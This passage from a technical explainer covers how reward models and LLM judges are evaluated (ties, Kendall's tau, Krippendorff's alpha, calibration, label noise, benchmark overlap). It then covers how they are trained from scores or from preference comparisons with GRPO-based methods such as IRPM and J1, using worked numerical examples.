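| PPE, human preference | 11.3% | 64.3% | 58.7% |
| PPE, correctness | 10.4% | 70.0% | 64.8% |

These differences can change the order of models on a leaderboard. The rule for ties also affects how much voting appears to help. When Song and colleagues averaged two scores per response, most ties disappeared and average accuracy rose by 2.4 points. If ties had been counted as wrong, the measured gain would have been about 5 points.

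When the right one of four responses ties for the top score, Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter for a four-way tie. They found that LLM judges rating responses from 1 to 10 often gave several the same rating, so they also asked each judge to pick the best of the four directly, and reported the result of whichever method did better. An LLM judge's published RewardBench 2 score may therefore come from picking the best of four, and may overstate how well the model scores responses one at a time.

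### Measuring a whole ranking

For GRPO, the whole order of the responses matters. Kendall's tau measures the accuracy of this order as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose four poems, from best to worst, get scores of 8, 6, 7 and 3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

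Wen and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_s)(C + D + T_t)}}$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order, $T_s$ is the number tied only in the scorer's ranking, and $T_t$ is the number tied only in the true ranking. If the scores had been 8, 7, 7 and 3, tau-b would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. If the scorer had ordered the two middle poems at random, tau-b would be 1 or 0.67 with equal chance, which averages 0.83. So tau-b gives more credit for a tie than half credit does, and a scorer that can't separate two responses does better on average by tying them than by ordering them at random.

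### Agreement on the numbers themselves

A scorer can put responses in the right order and still give them the wrong numbers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, is sensitive to this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same response. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the collection, whichever responses they belong to. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also works with more than two judges and with missing scores.

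In this example, a person and three model judges score the same three poems. Tau and alpha compare each model judge with the person.

| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Poem 3 | Kendall's tau | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Cautious judge | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Harsh judge | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Judge with two poems swapped | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

For the cautious judge, the squared differences from the person's scores are 1, 0 and 1, so their average, $D_o$, is 0.67. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six scores is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83.

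The better measure depends on how the scores are used. GRPO ignores a constant shift in the scores, so the harsh judge's scores would work as well as the person's, while the judge that swapped two poems would give the highest reward to the wrong one. But if a developer wanted to discard every poem that scored below 5, the judge that swapped two poems would keep and discard the same poems as the person, while the harsh judge would discard a poem that the person gave a 6.

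### Calibration

A scorer is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a scorer predicts the winner in each of 200 pairs of responses. For 100 of them it gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and is right 70 times. For the other 100 it gives 0.6 and is right 60 times. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 for the first 100 pairs and 0 for the rest. The average gap, 0.1, is called the expected calibration error.

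The scorer's accuracy is 65%. Lowering its predicted probabilities of 0.9 to 0.7 would remove its calibration error without changing any verdicts, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy can't reveal this error. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2, and 0.7 to about 0.85, so its score differences are too large when the scorer is confident.

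A written score such as 7 out of 10 isn't a probability, so evaluators have to decide what it should predict, for example the average rating people would give, before they can check its calibration.

### Whether a 7 always means the same thing

Almost all of these benchmarks compare responses only with other responses to the same prompt, so they don't test whether a 7 for a goldfish poem means the same as a 7 for a business letter. If a scorer gave every poem 3 extra points, the poems would stay in the same order, and neither accuracy nor Kendall's tau would change.

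Song and colleagues train their model by comparing responses to the same prompt, and they claim only that this makes its scores consistent for ranking such responses. That is enough for best-of-N selection and GRPO, but not for a developer who keeps every training example that scores 8 or more, or who averages scores over a varied test. A scorer that scores all poems too high could fill a dataset with mediocre poems and still get 100% on a benchmark that compares pairs of responses to the same prompt.

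One of the tests that Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-GRM comes closer to checking this. The test, ReaLMistake, contains single responses, each labeled as having an error or not. Its measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response without an error scores higher than a randomly chosen response with one. The two responses usually answer different prompts. The test checks only whether scores separate these two groups, so it doesn't check every level of a ten-point scale.

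### Doubtful labels

Wrong labels limit how accurately a benchmark can measure a scorer. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a scorer with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect scorer gets 95%, and a scorer with a true accuracy of 80% gets 77%.

Human preferences are the noisiest labels. Lambert and colleagues write that older human-preference test sets have accuracy ceilings of 60–70% because annotators disagree. But the ceiling is probably somewhat higher than the rate at which annotators agree. If two annotators agree on 65% of pairs, and all pairs are equally contentious, each annotator sides with the majority about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). A scorer that always sided with the majority would match 77% of individual labels. The best reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested averaged about 75% on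 these sets, above the 60–70% range. PPE's human votes presumably have a similar limit, so a score of 68% there may be better than it looks.

Labels made by models also need checking. For the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four responses to each prompt was most accurate. The two models' answers conflicted on about 30% of the prompts, which the researchers removed. However, two models can make the same mistake, and the removed prompts were probably among the harder ones. For math, the researchers checked every example by hand because even strong models were unreliable graders.

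IF-RewardBench has some of the best-documented labels. Where a script couldn't judge a response, two annotators did so separately, and a third person settled disagreements. A second round kept only the 71.2% of preferences that both reviewers accepted. Wen and colleagues report 95% agreement in that round and a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, which corrects for agreement by chance. About 75% of the constraints were met, so two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 62% of the time, and (0.95 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) is 0.87. Kappa was only 0.67 in the first round, which by the same calculation means the annotators disagreed on roughly one label in eight. When new annotators took the finished test, their rankings reached a tau-b of 0.755, which is a more realistic target for a model than 1.

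### Overlap with training data

A benchmark also overstates a scorer's accuracy if the scorer has trained on the benchmark's examples or on very similar ones. The risk is highest for benchmarks that reuse public material. RewardBench draws on well-known test sets, and PPE's correctness part uses questions from popular benchmarks such as MATH. Malik and colleagues made sure that no prompts in RewardBench 2 overlapped with twenty common evaluations, but anyone can train on the prompts now that they are public.

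The evidence that overlap has raised scores is indirect. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but much of that drop must come from harder questions and a lower chance level. Stronger evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for the ones they trained themselves. They suggest that some developers had optimized for the first version.

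In one comparison, several reward models were trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, some on preference data made for Tulu and others on the Skywork collection, which its developers selected from existing preference datasets. The Skywork-trained models scored 87–88% on RewardBench, against 76–79% for the others, but the two groups did about equally well on RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE.

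The training data could contain examples copied from RewardBench, or it could just resemble RewardBench. The results on RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, suggest that resemblance is at least part of the explanation. In the best run with each dataset, the Skywork data raised the Focus score from 71.3% to 93.7% and lowered factuality from 74.3% to 62.9%. Focus uses the same kind of off-topic answers as RewardBench's harder chat section, so the Skywork data seems to have taught the models to recognise those answers.

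## How is a model trained when each response already has a score?

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response and a numerical score from people or a stronger model. Developers can train a model to write only the score, or to reproduce a stronger judge's reasoning and score. They can also use reinforcement learning, usually after one of the other two methods, to reward the model for giving scores close to the known one.

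The first models trained on labelled scores were scalar. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes reward models trained to predict human ratings of five attributes by minimising the squared error. Two early generative scorers, Auto-J and Prometheus, instead learned to write a critique and then a verdict through next-word prediction. Prometheus's training set, Feedback Collection, has about 100,000 examples, and GPT-4 wrote the responses, the critiques and the scores from 1 to 5. *ALMA* (2024) instead used only about 4,000 scores, all from human annotators. The scores ranged from 0 to 10 because a five-point scale separated responses too poorly.

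### One recipe from start to finish

Liu, Yu and colleagues used all three methods. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with visible reasoning. A gold judge is the stronger model whose verdicts the researchers treat as the truth. It gave each response a whole number from 0 to 9. After filtering, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 scored responses.

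Some of these models learned to write only the score, with no reasoning before it. Supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the digit that the gold judge had given.

Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned by distillation to predict the gold judge's reasoning followed by its score. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge's reasoning averaged 982 tokens, so the score was about a thousandth of the text it learned to predict.

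Reinforcement learning then rewarded the score alone. The judge wrote eight judgements of the same response, and GRPO used this reward, where $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the trained judge's:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is invalid} \\ \dfrac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The largest possible error is 9 points, and its square is 81. If the gold score is 7, a guess of 6 earns 80/81, or 0.99, and a guess of 2 earns 56/81, or 0.69. An invalid output earns −1.

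In practice, this stage mostly repaired the malformed outputs that remained after distillation. The reward helps explain why. Suppose the correct score is 7, and of the eight judgements in a group, three give 7, four give 6 and one is malformed. GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.39 to the 7s, +0.37 to the 6s and −2.65 to the malformed output. Before this stage, 5–10% of outputs were malformed. At that rate, between a third and a bit over half of all groups would contain at least one malformed output, and in those groups giving a 7 rather than a 6 hardly changes the advantage.

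Reinforcement learning took more compute than supervised training. The best judges needed 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and every 100 steps took about 20 hours on 32 GPUs. The reasoning judges needed two or three passes of supervised training, and each pass took about 10 hours on 8 GPUs.

### How well the trained judges agreed with the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha.

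| Judge | Training | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | None | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B, score only | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.859 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 0.860 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.893 |

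Before training, the Qwen3 models were better judges when they reasoned first, except for the smallest, which often skipped its reasoning. Training made the gap between judging with and without reasoning much smaller. The trained 14-billion-parameter judge that wrote only a score performed better than one of the two distilled reasoning judges and worse than the other. Both reasoning judges were smaller models but wrote far more text.

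Some of that narrowing may come from alpha's sensitivity to scores that are consistently too high or too low, which either kind of training can correct. Pairwise judges have no scale to learn, and the gap between them hardly changed with training. Training pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 79.8% to 90.0% without reasoning and from 85.0% to 94.8% with it, so the trained judge without reasoning still made almost twice as many errors. Policies trained with the two kinds of pointwise judge also turned out very differently, even though the judges' agreement was similar.

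Judges trained on more reasoning reached higher agreement. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of outputs. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens on average and reached an alpha of 0.799, the medium-effort judge wrote 200 and reached 0.860, and the high-effort judge reached 0.893. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000, so its shorter reasoning may not fully explain its lower alpha.

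A rubric helped mainly before training. When the gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's alpha rose from 0.417 to 0.609. After training, the rubric raised alpha by only about 0.02.

### Near misses and wild guesses

Ordinary next-token training penalises a model based only on how much probability it gives the correct token. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that if the true score is 1, this training penalises probability placed on 5 no more than the same probability placed on 2.

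Suppose a goldfish poem's true score is 7. One model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4. Another model also gives 7 a probability of 0.6, but gives the other 0.4 to 2. Both models receive the same penalty, −log 0.6, or about 0.51.

Scores with several digits can make this worse. If the true score is 70, then 79 has the first digit right and 69 has neither right, although 69 is much closer. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025), a paper on scoring images, describes cases in which the penalty is smaller for the more distant number. It also finds that well-trained models give high probability to digits next to the correct one. The loss doesn't directly encode the order of the numbers, but models can presumably learn it from the data, because similar responses tend to have similar scores.

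A loss function made for numbers does. One method, RAFT, takes the squared difference between the model's expected score and the true score:

$$L = \Big(\sum_k k\,p(k) - s\Big)^2$$

The first model's expected score is 6.6 and its loss is 0.16. The second model's expected score is 5 and its loss is 4.

This loss has a weakness. A model that gives 5 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected score of exactly 7, and so a loss of zero, though it gives 7 no probability at all. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a variant of another method, Number Token Loss, that avoids this by using the average distance from the true number. As *DEL* (2026) writes it, the distance is an addition to the ordinary penalty:

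$$L = -\log p(s) + \alpha \sum_k p(k)\,|k - s|$$

The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$. The distance term is 0.4 for the model that put its remaining probability on 6, 2.0 for the one that put it on 2, and 2.0 for the one that split its probability between 5 and 9.

Chiang and colleagues combined the squared-error loss with written critiques to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Feedback Collection. At first, with GPT-4's critiques as targets, this did no better than ordinary training. The average Pearson correlation over four test sets was 0.556 with the combined method and 0.557 with ordinary training.

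The model had learned to score from GPT-4's critiques but had to use its own when judging. On the training data, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's critiques and 0.63 when it read its own. So the researchers had the model write new critiques for the training examples, discarded its scores, and paired the critiques with the original correct scores. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on this data. The typical error became 0.45 with either kind of critique, and the correlation on the test sets rose to 0.650.

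Much of this gain came from using the model's expected score instead of its written score. A model trained on the same self-written critiques with the ordinary loss reached 0.521 with its written score and 0.617 with its expected score. Switching to the number-aware loss added the remaining 0.033.

### Exact match, absolute error or squared error

Reinforcement learning raises the same question about distance. An exact-match reward gives 1 for the correct score and 0 for any other. An absolute-error reward falls in proportion to the error, and a squared-error reward falls slowly at first and then steeply. If a judge scores a response four times and the true score is 7, GRPO turns the three rewards into these advantages:

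| Judge's score | Exact match | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.87 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +0.65 | +0.77 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −0.39 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −1.43 | −1.62 |

Exact match discourages the 6 as strongly as the 2. Squared error mostly penalizes the 2 and hardly separates the 7 from the 6.

But if the judge writes only 7s and 6s, all three rewards produce identical advantages, because GRPO rescales the differences between rewards. The choice of reward matters only when the judgements are more spread out or all wrong, which should become rarer as the judge improves.

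This may be why *REAL* found so little difference between exact match and squared error. Its experiments started from the Mistral judge trained with the *TRACT* method, which had a correlation of 0.632 in *REAL*'s tests. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation to 0.641 with exact match and to 0.634 with squared error on the written score. Squared error on the expected score, together with a term for the probability of the correct score, raised it to 0.679.

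Their explanation is that a well-trained judge often writes the correct score in every sample, so a reward based on the written score is the same for all of them. The expected scores still differ. If the true score is 5, one critique may lead to an expected score of 4.99 and another to 4.70, so the first critique gets a higher reward.

*REAL* also corrects the score's probabilities directly, as supervised training would. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination, but the correlation was still 0.673 without the direct correction, so nearly all of the gain seems to come from telling better critiques from worse ones. There was no gain on the test set most like the training data, where the correlation fell from 0.939 to 0.932.

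Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DramaChain Bench*, use an absolute-error reward on the expected score. Their judges evaluate the storyboards, images and video clips that AI systems produce for short dramas. The target is the mean of several annotators' ratings from 1 to 5, so an exact-match reward would make little sense. If three people give a clip 4, 4 and 3, no whole number matches their mean of 3.67. After supervised training on rationales and scores, GRPO rewards each dimension of quality by

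$$r = 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - s|}{4}$$

An expected score of 3.17 for that clip would earn a reward of 0.875. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and finding the defects the annotators marked.

The trained judges agreed with people more closely than a prompted system with measuring tools did. Their correlation with human scores was 0.955 against 0.937 for images, and 0.851 against 0.800 for video. These correlations compare average scores over just 14 combinations of generating model and input method, so the gap for images in particular could be chance. They also don't show how much the reward contributed, because the trained judges had also learned from human labels.

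Other developers use different reward curves. In *FairJudge* (2026), the reward falls linearly as the error grows, until it reaches zero. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) uses an exponential curve whose main term drops from 1 for an exact answer to 0.37 for an error of one point and 0.14 for two. This curve separates near misses from exact answers much more sharply than squared error does.

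Some judges compare two responses and score both. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, the judge's reward depends on how closely its two helpfulness scores and its ranking match the annotators'. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also rewards the judge for scores close to the known ones, which helps when every sample in a group prefers the same response. This happened in 78% of groups, where a reward for the verdict alone would have taught the judge nothing, but the samples still differed in how close their scores were. The reward is −8 for an unreadable verdict, below the minimum of −6 for a readable one, so the judge never gains by breaking the format.

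Developers who evaluate their judges by correlation can't simply use correlation as the reward, because it can't be computed from a single score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use squared error instead, since the same prediction is best for both. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) adds an agreement statistic, computed over the 64 most recent outputs, to a squared-error reward.

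### What score rewards do to the critique

A reward for the score alone can make the critique worse. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write feedback on school essays and then a score, using a reward based on the score's absolute error. Its agreement with human graders was 0.802 on quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning to write only the score reached 0.784.

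Meanwhile, the feedback got worse. An LLM judge with a detailed rubric rated it 0.446 out of 1, down from 0.618 before training, and human evaluators preferred the untrained model's feedback in 89% of pairs. The researchers tracked one essay topic during training and found that feedback quality rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433, while scoring accuracy ended much higher than it started. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to predict the score directly from the essay, after which the reward no longer favored useful feedback.

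Adding a reward for the feedback fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. The feedback rating rose to 0.679, and agreement on scores was 0.803. Running an LLM judge at every step would have taken an estimated 959 hours, so the researchers checked the feedback every 30 steps and rewarded it only while its quality was below a threshold. The extra reward was active in 290 of 6,075 steps, and training took 156 hours.

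## How can a model learn to score single responses from comparisons alone?

Preference pairs are plentiful, because an annotator only has to pick the better of two responses. Scores for single responses are scarcer, and Song and colleagues chose to train on comparisons because such scores cost more to collect at scale. But a comparison gives only the order of two scores, and the model has to learn a scale from that. If an annotator preferred one goldfish poem to another, scores of 9 and 3 fit the label, and so do 6 and 5.

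A scalar reward model can easily learn to score single responses from comparisons because its score is a direct output of the network. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula can directly raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. A generative reward model samples a critique and then writes its score as text, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning. The model scores the responses, a program checks the scores against the label that records which response was preferred, and training makes judgements that agree with the label more likely. The methods differ mainly in which scores the program compares.

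### Scoring a set of responses together

The order is easiest to check when one output contains all the scores. DeepSeek-GRM, from April 2025, reads a request with all its responses and first writes principles, which are criteria suited to that request, such as originality and a steady rhythm for a poem. It then critiques the responses against those principles and, in the same output, gives each one a whole number from 1 to 10. Because the model writes the principles itself, training can improve them along with the critique. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight Google model, with this method, which they call Self-Principled Critique Tuning.

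The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. For each request, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgements. The researchers rejected every judgement that didn't give the labelled best response the highest score. If all three were right, they rejected those too, because the request was too easy.

This left out requests that the older model almost never judged correctly. For these, Liu and colleagues used hinted sampling, in which the prompt reveals the best response and the model writes one judgement. Hints keep hard requests in the training data, but the model sometimes skipped the analysis in its critiques and went straight to the right verdict, especially on reasoning tasks. Such critiques are poor training examples because the trained model will have to find errors without a hint.

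The unhinted judgements did turn out to be somewhat more useful than the hinted ones. Accuracy after this stage, averaged over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE, was 68.8% with all the data, 68.0% without the hinted judgements and 67.4% without the unhinted ones. Leaving out the general instruction data, about 1.07 million examples mixed in with 186,000 judgements, reduced accuracy far more, to 63.3%.

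The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using four judgements per example and this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the labelled best response has the highest score, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the second of four poems is the best. Scores of 6, 8, 7 and 5 earn +1, while 6, 8, 8 and 5 earn −1 because of the tie. Scores of 1, 8, 7 and 7 also earn +1, since the rule ignores the order of the other three poems. The rule trains the model to find the best response, which is what best-of-N selection needs, but not to rank the rest.

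Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from an example when all four of its judgements are right, so Liu and colleagues removed examples that a smaller DeepSeek model got right three times out of three. They also strengthened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, instead of rewarding correct formatting. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of request, such as RewardBench's chat questions.

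Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. Without the judgement data in the first stage, it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%. Either stage alone therefore produces most of the combined gain, so the filtered judgements are useful but not essential.

Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives each response its own number, but it reads the whole set of responses before scoring, so its judging is listwise. The training data included some single responses, but only to questions with checkable answers, where the correct score was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model therefore had no training data on whether a goldfish poem on its own should get a 6 or an 8.

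### Scoring each response alone

When the model judges one response at a time, the program has to compare scores from separate outputs. Song and colleagues' method, Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling (IRPM), compares groups of scores. For each preference pair, the model scores the chosen response four times and the rejected response four times, on a scale from 0.0 to 10.0, without ever reading the two together. The scores vary because the model's critiques differ from one judgment to the next.

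Suppose the chosen poem gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 7, and the rejected poem gets 5, 7, 6 and 6. The Bradley–Terry formula expects one score per response, but here each response has a whole distribution of possible scores. Song and colleagues therefore define the preference probability as the average of the Bradley–Terry probability over all the scores the model might write. They estimate it by comparing every chosen score with every rejected score:

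$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{G^2} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s^c_i - s^r_j)}}$$

Here $G$ is the number of judgements per response, $s^c_i$ is a chosen score and $s^r_j$ is a rejected one. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over random samples instead of over all possibilities. The example has 16 comparisons. Comparing a chosen score of 8 with a rejected score of 5 gives 0.95, comparing a chosen 6 with a rejected 7 gives 0.27, and the average of all 16 is 0.70.

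Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for each judgement. The most direct choice is that judgement's own average over its four comparisons, which Song and colleagues call the preference rule. They also tried four simpler rules. The AUC rule uses the share of opposing scores that a judgement beats. The mean rule compares a score with the average of the opposite group:

$$r^c_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^c_i > \bar{s}^r + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r^r_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s^r_j < \bar{s}^c - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

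The margin $\delta$ can be zero. The median rule replaces the average with the median. The interval rule uses a 95% confidence interval for the average, so a chosen score has to exceed the upper end of the rejected group's interval. With no margin, the four chosen scores earn these rewards:

| Chosen score | Preference | AUC | Mean | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
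| 8 | 0.86 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The rejected scores average 6, so under the mean rule the chosen 7s and 8 are high enough and the chosen 6 is not. The chosen scores average 7, so the rejected 5 and both rejected 6s earn +1, and the rejected 7 earns −1. A malformed output loses 0.5.

GRPO then computes advantages separately for each group. The three good judgements of the chosen poem get +0.58 each. The one that scored it 6 gets −1.73, as does the judgement that gave the rejected poem a 7. Training therefore mostly discourages the two critiques that led to a score on the wrong side, though no one decided what either poem's score should be.

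Song and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a public collection of human comparisons in which annotators also marked how much better the preferred response was. They dropped very long pairs and pairs marked only slightly better, which left about 21,000 of more than 40,000. They set the margin $\delta$ to 1 for pairs marked much better and to 0 for the rest. In the example, a margin of 1 would require a chosen score above 7, so only the 8 would earn +1.

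For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the weak preferences raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 70.7% to 72.9%, and adding the margin raised it to 74.0%. Four judgements per response were enough, as accuracy was 71.6% with two and 73.7% with eight. The judgements also have to differ from each other. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made them more alike and reduced accuracy to 72.1%.

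### Why rewarding larger margins made training collapse

Of the five rules, the preference rule follows the Bradley–Terry formula most closely, but training with it collapsed. Models trained with the other four all improved on the untrained 32-billion-parameter model.

Suppose the model already separates two poems well, with chosen scores of 8, 8, 8 and 9 and rejected scores of 4, 3, 5 and 4. Under the mean rule, every judgement gets a reward of +1, so all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. Under the preference rule, each 8 gets 0.978 and the 9 gets 0.992. GRPO turns this difference of 0.014 into advantages of −0.58 for each 8 and +1.73 for the 9. This pushes the model towards a 9 as strongly as the mean rule pushes it away from a real mistake.

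Song and colleagues found that the variance of the scores within each group kept growing during training. They describe a feedback loop in which a wider gap earns a higher reward, GRPO's normalisation amplifies the differences, and the scores move to the ends of the scale. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the gap widens more slowly as it grows, because at a gap of 4 points the penalty is only 0.02 and the correction is small. GRPO's rescaling removes this slowdown.

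The AUC rule caps the reward, because a judgement can at most beat all four opposing scores. But it compares individual scores, so one outlier in the opposite group can change several rewards. The rule also had the second-highest score variance. The interval rule is robust to outliers but gives few positive rewards. The mean and median rules had the lowest variance and the best results, with the mean rule slightly ahead.

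The theory behind IRPM doesn't fully explain why the mean rule works. Song and colleagues argue that IRPM works because its estimate of the preference probability becomes exact as the number of judgements grows, but this argument applies to the preference rule, which collapsed. The mean rule only roughly approximates the preference rule, and it seems to work because it stops rewarding the model once the responses are in the right order.

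### Four methods trained on the same data

To compare training methods, Song and colleagues trained four models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs.

| Training method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error regression | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM, mean rule | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

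Regression did worst, probably because the dataset has no absolute scores and the model presumably had to fit the strength of each preference. IRPM beat Bradley–Terry by 5.5 points. Without further training, Qwen3-32B averaged 72.9% when prompted to write a critique and a score, slightly more than the Bradley–Terry model. So most of IRPM's lead comes from its training, and a small part from reasoning before scoring.

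Despite its near-tie with IRPM, the pairwise model was much better on RM-Bench, where the responses often differ by one subtle error, and comparing them side by side probably makes the error easier to find. IRPM's lead on JudgeBench was about 12 of 350 pairs, so it could be chance. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, where both methods sampled the same number of judgements, the pairwise model was ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points at every number tested. Judging responses separately therefore seems to be slightly less accurate than comparing them.

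IRPM also takes longer to train. On the same hardware, the Bradley–Terry model took 21 hours, the pairwise generative method RM-R1 took 60, and IRPM took 82. The benefit comes after training, when IRPM needs only one judgement per response.

The advantage over Bradley–Terry is less consistent elsewhere. Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same Gemma model on all the compatible data from DeepSeek-GRM's training. It averaged 68.6%, compared with 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM. The Bradley–Terry model was clearly better on both parts of PPE, with a lead of 6.9 points on the questions with checkable answers, but it was 11.1 points worse on RMB.

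### Comparing one score with one score

Before IRPM, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a pointwise judge from comparisons with a simpler rule. The main J1 model is pairwise, but to train the pointwise one, Whitehouse and colleagues split each preference pair into two prompts, each with one response. The model scores each response from 0 to 10, and both judgements earn a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher. Whitehouse and colleagues call this distant supervision, because the label describes the pair and not the single response being judged.

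In this scheme a judgement's reward depends partly on which score it happens to be paired with. Suppose the program pairs the scores from the earlier example in order, giving 7 with 5, 8 with 7, 6 with 6, and 7 with 6. The judgement that gave the rejected poem a 7 earns a reward because its partner was an 8. A more sensible 6 for the same poem earns nothing because its partner was also a 6. IRPM's mean rule compares both scores with the chosen group's average of 7, so the 6 earns a reward and the 7 does not.

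Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless got good results. They trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs and tested them on the correctness part of PPE. A pairwise judge is "always right" on a pair if it is right in both orders, and the pair is undecided if the verdict changes with the order. For a pointwise judge, an undecided pair is a tie. The last column averages the pairwise judges' accuracy over the two orders and gives the pointwise judges half credit for ties.

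| Judge | Always right | Undecided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| 8B pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

By the strict measure, which Whitehouse and colleagues emphasize, the pointwise judges do much better. By average accuracy, the three smaller judges are about equal and the larger pairwise judge is slightly ahead. So the pointwise judges leave far fewer comparisons undecided, but they aren't much better at recognising good answers. It is still impressive that a model lost almost no average accuracy when trained on one response at a time with labels that compare two.

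Whitehouse and colleagues found that the pointwise judge gave chosen and rejected responses scores that were closer together than those from a pairwise judge that also writes scores. They attribute this to the pointwise judge's training, in which it never compares two responses directly.

### Steps in the reward, and a contradictory result

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same comparison as IRPM. Each score is compared with the mean of the opposite group, and a score on the wrong side of that mean gets a reward of 0. A score on the right side gets 1.2 if it differs from the mean by up to 2 points and 1.4 if it differs by more. In the running example, the chosen 7s and the 8 get 1.2 and the 6 gets 0. GRPO turns these rewards into the same advantages as those from IRPM's mean rule.

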